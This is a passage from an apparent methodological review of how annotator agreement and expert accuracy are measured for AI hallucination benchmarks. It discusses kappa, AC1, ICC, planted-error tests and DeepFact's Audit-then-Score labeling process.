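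Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox and regard the low figure as biased. That criticism of kappa seems too strong. In the rare-error batch, at least one labeler marked a hallucination in 7 answers, but both did in only 2 of them. Those 7 answers matter a lot to people who use a benchmark to study hallucinations.

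AC1 has the opposite problem. Suppose A reads all 100 answers and finds seven hallucinations, while B marks everything as supported without reading. They agree on 93 answers. Kappa is 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.92, which is higher than for two people who both read the answers. When hallucinations are rare, a high AC1 shows that the labelers rarely disagreed, but not that they can find the same hallucinations.

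Kappa and AC1 also shouldn't be read on the same scale. Many papers describe kappa in words, with values from 0.41 to 0.60 counting as "moderate" and values above 0.80 as "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that this scale is inappropriate for AC1 and that the two coefficients can't be compared. The four counts are the most useful thing for a paper to report, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from them.

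### Rare labels in published studies

Real data show the same effect. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which isn't about hallucinations, annotators answered "yes" to one yes-or-no question only 11.8 percent of the time. Kappa for that question was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, although both correspond to raw agreement of about 88 percent.

*PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) uses AC1 because it is less sensitive to rare labels. Models wrote deliberately hallucinated answers to 4,000 Persian questions, and three people judged whether each answer really was hallucinated. At least two of the three thought so for 96 percent of the answers. AC1 was 0.89 for the answers and 0.91 for a similar set of summaries. If the figure for questions covers all 4,000 answers, Fleiss' kappa on the same votes would be between about 0.17 and 0.43, depending on how the votes were split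 on the 4 percent that failed. The AC1 is good evidence that most of the planted hallucinations were real, which is what the researchers needed to know, but weak evidence that the three people could agree on which ones had failed.

*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) gave six models the definitions of 200 Persian idioms and proverbs and asked for the matching expression. Two native speakers labeled each output as correct, as a real expression with the wrong meaning, or as hallucinated, meaning that no such expression exists. As a check on the published figures, the last column below shows the kappa that would follow from the raw agreement if both labelers had used the three labels in the same proportions as the final key.

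| Model | Hallucinated | Raw agreement | Reported kappa | Expected kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 86.5% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.5% | 91.5% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.0% | 88.0% | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemma3-27B | 39.5% | 87.5% | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5% | 94.0% | 0.58 | 0.87 |

Qwen has the highest raw agreement and the lowest kappa. According to the paper, agreement rises with a model's hallucination rate because native speakers easily recognize clear fabrications, while stronger models produce more borderline cases. This explanation fits Qwen but not the other models. DeepSeek-V3 has the second-highest hallucination rate and the lowest agreement, and GPT-4.1 has the second-lowest rate and the second-highest agreement.

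Rare labels don't explain Qwen's low kappa either. With 94 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.58 requires chance agreement of about 86 percent, so one label would have to cover more than nine-tenths of the outputs. The most common label covered about 70 percent, and the 6 percent of outputs in dispute are too few to account for the difference. The published kappa may therefore contain a mistake or come from a different set of outputs. Gemma's figure has a similar but smaller discrepancy.

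The rare-label effect does appear in the study's translation task, where models had to find Persian equivalents for English idioms. Qwen hallucinated 94 percent of the time, the labelers agreed on 95.9 percent of its outputs, and kappa was 0.58. Calculating kappa from the agreement rate and the label proportions gives about 0.64 for Qwen and comes within 0.02 of the reported value for each of the other five models. The high raw agreement need not mean that Qwen's hallucinations were especially easy to recognize, since someone who marked every one of its translations as hallucinated would have matched the final key 94 percent of the time.

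Measured agreement was much lower on a scale where nearly every response scored well. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied an AI system that answers questions using the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three annotators rated 100 of its responses from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the retrieved articles. The mean was 4.78 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01. Ratings for relevance and for the quality of the retrieved articles varied more, with means of about 4.2 and alphas of 0.50 and 0.60.

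The alpha of 0.01 means that the lower ratings were scattered, with different annotators marking down different responses. Hussain and Nielbo argue that it doesn't reflect real disagreement, because even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near zero if nearly every response received the same rating. This is wrong, since alpha would be 1 if all three annotators had given 98 responses a 5 and the same two responses a 3. The high mean still suggests that serious problems were rare. The ratings may not have been pure noise, since their averages correlated at 0.59 with an automatic grader's scores. Alpha also falls when one annotator is consistently stricter than the others, even if they all rank the responses similarly.

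### How precise is an agreement figure?

Labelers usually double-label only a sample, and a different sample would give a somewhat different agreement figure. A confidence interval shows how much difference to expect. Valjakka and colleagues had a second person label 300 short answers for factual correctness, and the two labelers agreed on 271 of them. About 45 percent of the answers in the full dataset were hallucinated, so this is a real example close to the balanced batch. Kappa was 0.808, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.729 to 0.879.

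Valjakka and colleagues calculated the interval by bootstrapping. They drew questions at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, until they had a new sample of the same size, and then recomputed kappa. They did this 1,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how precise the original figure is. In every draw, they kept the three models' answers to each question together. A confusing question can cause disputes about all three answers, so treating the 300 answers as unrelated would probably have made the interval too narrow.

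Small samples make it hard to compare agreement across kinds of questions. Kappa was 0.832 (interval 0.642 to 0.968) for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 0.690 (0.544 to 0.816) for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each figure comes from about 100 answers and the intervals overlap, so a new sample could easily reverse the order, even though misconceptions could plausibly cause more disputes.

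Rare hallucinations make kappa less precise as well as lower. The standard approximate formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.92 for the balanced batch and about −0.09 to 0.56 for the rare-error batch. If both labelers had instead marked as "supported" the two answers they agreed were hallucinated, kappa for the rare-error batch would have dropped from 0.23 to −0.05. A kappa of 0.23 from such a batch is therefore very weak evidence of how well the labelers agree.

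These intervals account for which answers were sampled but not for who graded them. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* tested the effect of who graded by leaving out one annotator at a time. Alpha for a single annotator's grades was 0.571, and it stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever annotator was left out, so no one person was responsible for the result. Studies with only two labelers can't run this test, because leaving one out leaves no one to compare with.

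### What makes a task harder to agree on?

Fleiss' kappa on TRIVIA+ was only 0.46, well below the interval for Valjakka and colleagues' short answers. About a third of the TRIVIA+ answers are unfaithful, so the rarity of unfaithful answers probably explains little of the gap. The tasks were also very different. Valjakka and colleagues' labelers started from a reference answer of a few words and chose between two labels, while TRIVIA+ labelers chose among four labels for each sentence and worked with articles averaging 9,300 characters. A labeler can overlook the one relevant line in a text that long, and two labelers will often overlook different lines. The TRIVIA+ researchers had also selected questions on which errors were likely.

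Agreement can be much higher when annotators don't have to search for evidence themselves. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared model responses with verified answers and supporting evidence. Kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. This is mostly evidence that people can consistently compare a response with a correct answer in front of them, not that they would have agreed on the answer by themselves.

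Agreement probably also depends on the kind of claim. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, sort the invented numbers in summaries of financial reports by how hard they are to detect. Simple pattern-matching software can pick out sums of money with a currency sign or name. Detecting other invented figures, such as "growth of 11%", requires checking them against the source. Claims that only imply a quantity, such as "maintained stable debt levels", also require a judgment about meaning. Labelers can find every debt figure in a report and still disagree about how much debt can change before it stops being stable.

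Finer categories also lower agreement. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a set of Arabic questions and answers, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the detailed type. All three figures probably overstate agreement between experts. Each of the four experts labeled a separate subject area, so no two of them judged the same answer. The kappas instead compare each expert's labels with those of reviewers who were checking them, and accepting a reasonable label is easier than arriving at it independently.

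Broad judgments of quality depend more on each person's standards. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Its five "domain experts" were social science students with a background in European affairs. They judged whether each answer was free of hallucinations and whether it was publishable with minor edits, and two careful people could easily disagree on the second question. The study can't measure their agreement precisely, because they submitted 551 evaluations of 449 answers, so at most 102 answers had a second reviewer.

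### When experts' ratings don't match at all

For numerical ratings, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the rated items, rather than from differences between raters or from noise. An ICC of 1 means that the raters gave each item the same score, so all the variation is between items. An ICC of 0 means that knowing one rater's score for an item doesn't help predict another's.

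In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 21 AI-written research analyses without knowing which system had produced them. The systems had been asked to use public gene-activity data to predict which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for the experts' ratings of overall quality, on a seven-point scale, was −0.15.

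An estimated share of variation can be negative, although the true share can't, when two scores for the same item differ more than scores for different items do. For example, if one expert gives two analyses a 5 and a 6 and the other gives them a 6 and a 5, both analyses average 5.5 and all the variation is disagreement. An estimate of −0.15 from only 21 analyses of fairly similar quality gives no sign of a shared ranking, but it doesn't show that the experts systematically contradicted each other.

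The study tested whether a package of medical research instructions and tools improved the analyses. Analyses written with the package scored 0.39 points higher on average (interval −0.04 to 0.90), but the two experts' scores for the same analysis differed by an average of 0.67 points. Yao and colleagues rightly treat the result as exploratory. Agreement was also poor when the experts rated methodological quality instead, with an ICC of 0.02.

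Averaging over more raters can improve reliability if the reliability of a single rating is above zero. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has an expected reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for one annotator, which is below the level that Krippendorff considers reliable, but an ICC of 0.802 for panel averages. The formula gives almost exactly this value for three annotators. However, averaging removes only the errors that raters make independently of one another.

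### Why agreement is not accuracy

Labelers can also make the same mistake. If both labelers of the bridge summary had overlooked the weight limit for trucks, they would have agreed perfectly, and the resulting error in the answer key would not have been visible in any agreement statistic. People with the same training, instructions and time pressure are likely to share some blind spots. Subtle errors are especially easy for everyone to miss, as Cecil and Freedman's labelers did.

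The rate at which two labelers agree limits how high their average accuracy can be, but it guarantees very little accuracy. If each answer in the balanced batch has one correct verdict, then one labeler must be right and the other wrong on each of the 10 disputed answers. Their average accuracy therefore can't be higher than 95 percent, but it could be as low as 5 percent if they were wrong about all 90 answers on which they agreed.

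In practice, accuracy is well above that floor, and agreement is some evidence that a label is correct. After two rounds of training, individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77 percent of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89 percent of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, two annotators who agreed would have been right at least 92 percent of the time. The difference is small and based on rounded averages, but it is consistent with annotators sharing some of their mistakes.

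Labelers can also agree because they follow the same questionable rule. For example, people who follow RAGTruth's rule about unknown values will agree whether or not the rule is good. Valjakka and colleagues similarly point out that agreement among people who check answers against a reference doesn't establish that their labels measure truth.

Careful labelers can still have low agreement because some claims have no single right verdict, as Min and colleagues found when they examined their labelers' disputes. Forcing agreement on such claims, with a stricter rule or a persuasive colleague, would raise kappa without making the answer key more correct. It is better to report these claims separately, so that a model doesn't lose points for taking a defensible side.

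### Comparing a model's agreement with people's

Researchers also use these statistics to compare an automatic grader's labels with human ones. If a grader agrees with experts 80 percent of the time, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agree with each other. If they agree 82 percent of the time, the grader does nearly as well as another expert would, at least by this measure. If they agree 98 percent of the time, the grader makes many mistakes that an expert wouldn't.

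In Valjakka and colleagues' study, two people agreed with a kappa of 0.808, which is the natural benchmark for the automatic methods. With instructions that matched the human criterion, GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.78 with the main labeler on one model's answers, 0.77 on another's and 0.62 on the third's. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that all the automatic methods agree with a person substantially less than two people agree with each other. That conclusion is too strong for the two higher figures, which fall well inside the human kappa's interval of 0.729 to 0.879. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since the human figure covers 300 answers and the model figures cover all 900.

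The kappa between human experts can also show whether a grader's low kappa is due to rare labels. When GPT-4.1 graded Qwen's idiom translations in *FFE-HALLU*, its kappa with the human answer key was 0.06. Almost all of those translations were hallucinated, which lowers kappa for any grader. But the two native speakers had reached a kappa of 0.58 on Qwen's translations, so most of the shortfall comes from GPT-4.1's grading.

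A grader can agree with people more than they agree with each other and still be useless. A program that labels every answer in the rare-error batch as supported, without reading any of them, matches A on 93 answers and B on 93, while A and B match each other on only 90. The program has the higher raw agreement, but it will never find a hallucination, and its kappa with either person is 0.

This problem affects a comparison in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026). Three domain experts checked labels from an automated pipeline and found nearly all of them correct, but kappa among the experts was only 0.067. The pipeline agreed with the experts 95.7 percent of the time, more often than they agreed with each other, and the paper takes this as evidence that the pipeline performs within the range of human experts. But if each expert rejects a few labels and they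 rarely reject the same ones, each will agree with the pipeline more than with the other experts, whatever the quality of the labels. The paper also reports PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for the imbalance. With two possible labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, which is 0.80 for both the balanced batch and the rare-error batch. It therefore can't distinguish experts who find the same errors from experts who approve nearly everything.

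## How accurate are experts when the right answer is known?

Researchers can find mistakes that agreement statistics miss by hiding claims whose correct labels they already know among the ordinary ones and counting how many each labeler gets right. *DeepFact*, first released in March 2026, used this method, and its PhD-level specialists labeled 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. Most of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so this figure is easy to misread.

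### How DeepFact made its hidden claims

The specialists checked deep research reports, which are long documents that an AI agent writes after searching the web and reading many sources. In DeepFact's pilot study, a single difficult claim could take hours to check. An annotator who specialized in one branch of language-model research also worked more slowly and made more errors on a report about another branch.

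The main study used current PhD students because more senior researchers in the pilot had often been less familiar with fine details. The students specialized in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each student chose two or three narrow topics and wrote six questions that the published literature could answer. Three AI research systems wrote reports on these questions, and the student picked the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. Pay averaged about $30 an hour and depended on passing the hidden test.

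The resulting test set has 621 claims, each a full sentence, from 15 reports. Each specialist had three reports, which suggests that only five people took the test.

The researchers knew the right answer for 143 claims in advance. They had introduced errors into 120 of them, using a list of 22 error types grouped by the stage of research at which they arise: collecting evidence, analyzing it or generalizing from it. One altered sentence swapped two papers on antibiotic resistance, crediting each with the other's finding. Another changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in every 300. A third, in a report on language learning, changed persistence from "among the factors" behind better listening scores to the "primary factor". All three sentences still sound plausible, and a reader would need to open the cited papers or know them well to notice the errors. The other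 23 were supported claims whose narrow scope made them easier to verify.

About a month after the main study, the researchers showed the specialists how they had made each hidden claim and asked whether the official verdict was right. The specialists agreed in all but one case (99.3 percent). People accept an error much more easily after someone has pointed it out, but the check makes it unlikely that many of the "errors" were true statements.

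### What the 60.8 percent means

The specialists gave correct verdicts on 87 of the 143 hidden claims, or 61 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 53 to 69 percent. That calculation treats the claims as unrelated, so the real uncertainty is larger. There were perhaps five specialists, so one tired or unusually trusting person could move the result by several points.

Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have been right on at least 84 percent of the hidden claims. The specialists had no reason to do this, since they didn't know which claims were hidden, and only about 41 percent of the whole test set was unsupported under the final answer key. The 60.8 percent figure mainly reflects how often they missed planted errors, so it can't be a general accuracy rate for experts.

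The published totals imply that the specialists caught between 53 and 72 percent of the planted errors. They gave 56 wrong verdicts on 120 altered claims and 23 supported ones. If all 56 were on altered claims, they missed 47 percent of the planted errors. If 23 of the 56 were on the supported claims, they missed 33 planted errors, or 28 percent. The true detection rate is probably nearer 53 percent, because 72 percent would require them to have rejected every supported claim.

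Accuracy on ordinary claims could be very different. Outside the altered claims, 27 percent of the test set was unsupported. If specialists caught 53 percent of those errors, as they did with the hidden claims, and accepted every supported claim, they would be right 87 percent of the time. This estimate is optimistic because real specialists would also reject some supported claims, but it shows how much accuracy depends on the share of claims that are unsupported.

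An answer key that misses between a quarter and a half of subtle errors will still result in undeserved credit for models that make them. The specialists also reported high confidence in their verdicts, so confidence ratings would probably not have identified the weak labels.

### Doctors and teachers looking for planted errors

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) provides a more balanced test, since about half of its clinical texts contain one planted medical error. People with medical backgrounds made some of the texts from exam questions by writing a wrong answer into the patient's story. The others are real notes from three hospital systems at the University of Washington. Medical students altered half of these notes, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. The texts are therefore judged on medical correctness and consistency within the note,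 rather than on grounding in a separate source.

Two doctors judged 569 of the 925 texts in the test set without seeing the answers. One correctly identified whether a text had an error 79.6 percent of the time, and the other 71.6 percent. About 51 percent of the test set has an error, so someone who always gave the same answer would score close to 50 percent. This makes the doctors' accuracy easier to interpret than the accuracy figures from DeepFact.

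The difference between the doctors is harder to interpret because their sets of notes only partly overlapped, so one may have had easier notes overall. Their published percentages are consistent with 203 correct verdicts out of 255 for one doctor and 222 out of 310 for the other.

The study by Ben Abacha and colleagues provides weak evidence for their conclusion that doctors outperform language models at this task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at detecting errors, scored 70.2 percent on the full test set, well within the lower-scoring doctor's margin of error. The models also date from 2024, so the results can't show how doctors compare with current ones.

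The doctors and models made different kinds of mistakes. OpenAI's o1-preview flagged 95 percent of the texts that had an error, but its overall accuracy was only 67.5 percent, which means it also flagged about 62 percent of the correct texts. The two doctors caught roughly 81 and 71 percent of the errors and seem to have flagged about a quarter of the correct texts. A hospital that wants to miss as few errors as possible might prefer the model, if staff could investigate all the false alarms.

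Deciding that a text contains an error is also easier than finding it. On the hospital notes, the doctor with the higher overall score was right about whether there was an error 76 percent of the time, but identified the right sentence, or correctly found no error, only 42 percent of the time. The planted errors contradicted other parts of the note, so the doctor may often have noticed the conflict but marked the wrong sentence as the error, which a yes-or-no score still counts as correct.

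The doctors' results are also easy to misquote. *MEDEC* scores corrections by how closely they resemble a reference correction. On the exam texts, the best model, o1-preview, scored 0.7043, higher than either doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that score alongside 0.7742 for the best doctor, but the doctor's score is for the hospital notes.

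Another test involved judgments of quality rather than facts. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) took an AI system's ratings of educational videos, changed some by at least two points on a five-point scale, and showed the ratings to 12 people with teaching experience. The raters were told that the system could be wrong, but not that errors had been planted. They caught 44 percent of 26 planted errors and objected to 10 percent of 80 sound ratings.

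These results show why accuracy is a poor summary. The teachers' two rates together give an accuracy of about 79 percent, far above DeepFact's 60.8 percent, even though the teachers caught a smaller share of the planted errors.

| Test | Who checked | Items with an error | Accuracy | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepFact* | PhD students in their own fields | 84% | 60.8% | 53–72% |
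| *MEDEC* | Doctor 1 | about 51% | 79.6% | about 81% |
| *MEDEC* | Doctor 2 | about 51% | 71.6% | about 71% |
| *EduPanel* | 12 people with teaching experience | 25% | about 79% | 44% |

The last column doesn't rank the groups by skill either, because their tasks differed. The doctors worked from a short text, and many of the errors contradicted other parts of it, while DeepFact's specialists had to search a whole literature.

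### Are planted errors like real ones?

The results of all these tests apply to natural errors only if people miss those about as often as planted ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in research papers, says its most important limitation is that nobody knows how well planted errors represent natural ones.

The grader that scored almost perfectly on HaluEval's planted errors did much worse on natural ones, and other software shows a similar gap. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on answers that a model drew from databases. Checks with fixed rules stopped every planted error of the kind they were designed for, and checks based on a language model's judgment stopped 70 to 90 percent. The system stopped only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers that the model produced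 on its own.

It isn't clear that people would show the same pattern. DeepFact planted errors that were meant to be subtle, so some may be harder to notice than a typical AI mistake. A direct test would compare how well the same experts catch planted errors with how well they catch natural errors that a slower, more thorough review had confirmed.

Known-answer tests also leave out the claims that are hardest to settle. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 altered ratings because they wanted only errors that a rater could verify from the video and that had a clear consensus. Such a consensus is often missing in practice. *Decide less, communicate more* (2026) found that some medical claims from social media were too vague for clinical experts to match with any clinical trial, and that the final verdict often involved subjective judgment. An accuracy figure such as 60.8 percent can't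 be calculated for claims like these, because they have no agreed right answer.

### Audit-then-Score

DeepFact changed how it built its answer key because its specialists had scored low. It kept the specialists but had AI agents look for labels that might be wrong, a method it calls Audit-then-Score.

Suppose that Labeler A had worked alone on the bridge summary and recorded "Trucks must still take the detour" as Supported. A model that correctly answers "Contradicted" would normally lose a point. Under Audit-then-Score, the model submits its verdict with its evidence, the sentence in the notice about trucks over 20 tons. An auditor, usually a human expert, compares this evidence with the reason behind the existing label. If the model's case is stronger, the auditor changes the answer key before the researchers calculate the score, and the model gets the point.

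In symbols, let *y_i* be the current label for claim *i*, and let *ŷ_i* be the model's verdict. The revised label *y_i*′ is

*y_i*′ = *ŷ_i* if the two differ and the auditor accepts the model's case, and *y_i*′ = *y_i* otherwise.

The model's score on *N* claims is then

(1 / *N*) × Σ 1[*ŷ_i* = *y_i*′].

The revised key becomes the starting point for the next model.

DeepFact's specialists labeled all the claims by themselves, then went through three rounds of disputes with progressively stronger agents. SmolAgents is an existing open-source agent, and DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own fact-checker.

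| Round | Agent disputing the labels | Accuracy on the hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of all expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three later rounds together took about half as much time as the first labeling. A claim in the last two rounds took about 30 percent as long as one in the first, partly because the specialists already knew the reports. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the better results to the change of task. Experts who start from scratch have to find and interpret the evidence themselves, while auditors can concentrate on comparing two cases already written out.

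The researchers also estimated the effect of fewer audits by replaying the process with some disputes left unresolved. Final accuracy would have been 85.3 percent if experts had ruled on half of the disputes in each round, and 89.5 percent if they had ruled on three-quarters. A project with a small budget could therefore get most of the benefit with fewer audits.

### Who corrected whom

DeepFact also reports how the verdicts on the hidden claims changed when the specialists audited an agent. The totals match the first audit round. Converting the percentages to numbers of claims gives:

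| Specialist's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Specialist's verdict after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 (44.8%) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 (22.4%) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 (13.3%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 (11.2%) |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 (5.6%) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 (2.8%) |

The agent alone was right about 104 of the 143 claims, or 73 percent, much better than the specialists working alone. The specialists reached 80 percent after the audit, so they did more than copy the agent's answers. They and the agent often made different mistakes, and the specialists were fairly good at recognizing which answer was better. The audit correctly settled 51 of the 63 claims on which they had disagreed.

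The researchers emphasize that a wrong agent misled the specialists on only 2.8 percent of the hidden claims, but those claims include many on which the agent was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The specialist was right and the agent wrong on 23 claims, and the specialist gave up the correct answer on four of them, or 17 percent. The sample is small, but it suggests that a persuasive and mistaken agent is a real risk. The risk could grow as models become better at arguing for their answers, unless they also become right more often.

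The process also misses errors that the agent and the key share, as with 16 claims in this round, because only disagreements are reviewed. Even an auditor who ruled correctly on every dispute would have reached only 89 percent accuracy in this round. A later agent can expose some of these shared errors if it makes different mistakes from the earlier one. By the end, 13 of the hidden claims still had the wrong label.

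### How much of the improvement comes from auditing?

The rise from 60.8 to 90.9 percent is too large to be due to chance in the researchers' choice of claims. Even the small gain in the last round remained when they resampled whole reports, with an interval of 1.4 to 7.9 points. But we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from the change of task.

By the last round, the specialists had seen many of the claims several times, and each agent had supplied better evidence than the one before. They might have caught some of the errors on a second reading without help. Separating these effects would have required a comparison group that rechecked the same claims without an agent, and perhaps another that received the agent's sources but not its verdict.

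Audit-then-Score sends only disputes to the auditor. When the specialist and the agent are both wrong about whether a claim is supported, there is normally no dispute, so the claim is not reviewed again. This explains why the table of corrections shows no specialist going from wrong to right when the agent was also wrong, and it means the table does not settle the question.

Another objection is that the answer key may drift toward the verdicts of the models used to challenge it. DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4 percent on the finished benchmark with GPT-4.1 and 87.2 percent with GPT-5, but both versions had already helped to revise the key, and each accepted challenge had moved it toward their verdicts. GPT-Researcher, a competing system, scored 69.1 percent. The researchers did not use it to challenge labels because it did worse than DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. That was a sensible way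 to save experts' time, but some of the 14-point gap between GPT-Researcher and the GPT-4.1 version may come from labels that GPT-Researcher could have successfully challenged.

The researchers acknowledge the risk of drift and describe several safeguards. The specialists didn't know how good each agent was, and the instructions warned them that both the agents and their own labels contained errors. No agent can change the answers to the hidden claims, so falling accuracy on them would show that the key was getting worse. AI agents will do most of the auditing in future versions, but the researchers plan to bring experts back once revisions have changed more than 5 percent of the verdicts.

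The hidden claims are the best of these safeguards, but they mostly test for planted errors. An answer key could become very accurate on those while its standards for ordinary claims shift, for example on how much evidence a broad statement needs. When the researchers rechecked the ordinary claims after a month, specialists gave the same verdict 92.7 percent of the time. But the specialists could see all the agents' verdicts and reasons during this check, so it shows that their views were stable, not that they were correct or independent of the agents.

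They also tried a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if a human and an AI auditor both agreed. Accuracy rose from about 86 to 88 percent in the second audit round and fell by one claim, from 90.9 to 90.2 percent, in the third. Requiring both to agree blocks some good revisions as well as bad ones, and here the two effects roughly canceled out.

### Rechecking older datasets

If specialists can miss this many errors, the answer keys of older fact-checking datasets probably contain mistakes too. DeepFact ran DeepFact-Eval on three of these datasets and rechecked the claims where the result differed from the official label.

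SciFact (2020) pairs scientific claims with abstracts that support or refute them. DeepFact-Eval matched the official label on 159 of 188 claims, or 84.6 percent. For 12 of the 29 disagreements, the reviewers judged that the abstract didn't justify the label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labeled as supported. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants, but it also reported a rare mutation that was more frequent among patients.

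Experts then compared the two sides' reasons for the other 17 disagreements, without knowing which side had given which reasons. They couldn't decide on seven, and preferred the model's reasons in four of the remaining ten. The researchers applied that 40 percent rate to all 17, which gives the model about seven more correct answers. Counting these and the 12 answers with faulty labels as correct raises its estimated accuracy to 178 out of 188, or 94.7 percent.

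Most of this increase depends on counting all 12 faulty labels in the model's favor. That is generous, since an abstract that fails to support one verdict doesn't necessarily support the opposite one. Some disagreements also arose because the model and the original labels used different criteria. One SciFact claim is that ADHD drugs don't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events, and its abstract supports this. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim because of newer research with longer follow-up. The model may be right about the drugs, but the original label is still correct if the question is whether that abstract supports the claim.

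Factcheck-Bench contains claims from language models' answers to general questions. DeepFact-Eval matched 82.0 percent of the labels in a sample of 200, and the researchers estimate that its real accuracy was 93.0 percent. They attribute 32 of the 36 disagreements to doubtful labels, but 93.0 percent corresponds to counting DeepFact-Eval as correct in only 22 of them. Some of the claims had no clear answer, such as whether China's Olympic success since the 1980s has been "remarkable". The researchers reviewed this dataset themselves, and they had also built DeepFact-Eval, which would benefit if they judged the labels wrong.

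The disagreements were most frequent on ExpertQA, a dataset in which specialists judged answers to their own questions. The researchers took 100 claims that the specialists had rated "definitely correct" and 100 rated "definitely incorrect", and DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of the 200 ratings. They set aside 14 of the disputed claims that were not checkable statements, such as advice to narrow down a question, and gave 30 of the rest to new experts, who saw neither the original rating nor the model's verdict. The new experts agreed with the model on 28. The researchers let them use search engines and AI tools, so their verdicts may not be fully independent of how a model would approach the question. Even so, this result is strong evidence that many of the disputed ratings were wrong.

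These audits are all biased in the model's favor because they rechecked only the claims on which the model and the label disagreed. Rechecking those claims can raise the model's estimated accuracy but cannot lower it, and claims on which both were wrong still count as correct answers. If 5 percent of the 164 agreements on Factcheck-Bench were shared mistakes, correcting those as well would lower the model's accuracy from 93 percent to about 89 percent.

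Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test against an imperfect one. Retesting only the patients whose results conflict is called discrepancy analysis. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates.

Because of the same selection, such an audit cannot directly show a dataset's label error rate. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity benchmarks by flagging questions on which at least half of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. An AI fact-checker with access to authoritative sources examined 998 flagged questions and found that the official answer was wrong for 23.8 percent. The paper states that this rate applies to the questions it examined, not to the benchmarks as a whole. The overall rate is probably much lower, since the flags were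 meant to pick out suspicious questions.

A better audit also checks a random sample of the claims that nobody disputes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) did this for a system that answers questions using European heart-disease guidelines. An automatic verifier had accepted 14,274 claims, and a second AI judge disputed some of them. An expert reviewed 100 of the accepted claims without seeing either verdict. The expert found errors in 27.3 percent of the disputed claims and 2.2 percent of the randomly chosen ones. The errors were small but could matter to a patient, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

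The paper recommends concentrating human review on the claims that the second judge disputed, which is clearly where a reviewer will find errors fastest. But its overall estimate that 3.2 percent of accepted claims are wrong implies that only about 4 percent of the claims were disputed. About two-thirds of the remaining errors would then be among the undisputed claims. The estimate rests on just five errors, so the true share could be quite different, but an audit of only the disputed claims would have missed any errors among the undisputed ones.

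## When can an automatic grader stand in for an expert?

Checking claims by hand is too slow for most evaluations of current models. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from ten AI answers to research questions. This took around ten hours, because the students first had to understand the papers the answers cited. The full benchmark has 950 multi-turn conversations, so at the same pace, checking one answer from each would take about 950 hours per model. Most hallucination scores therefore come from automatic graders, and people label only a small sample to check whether the grader can be trusted.

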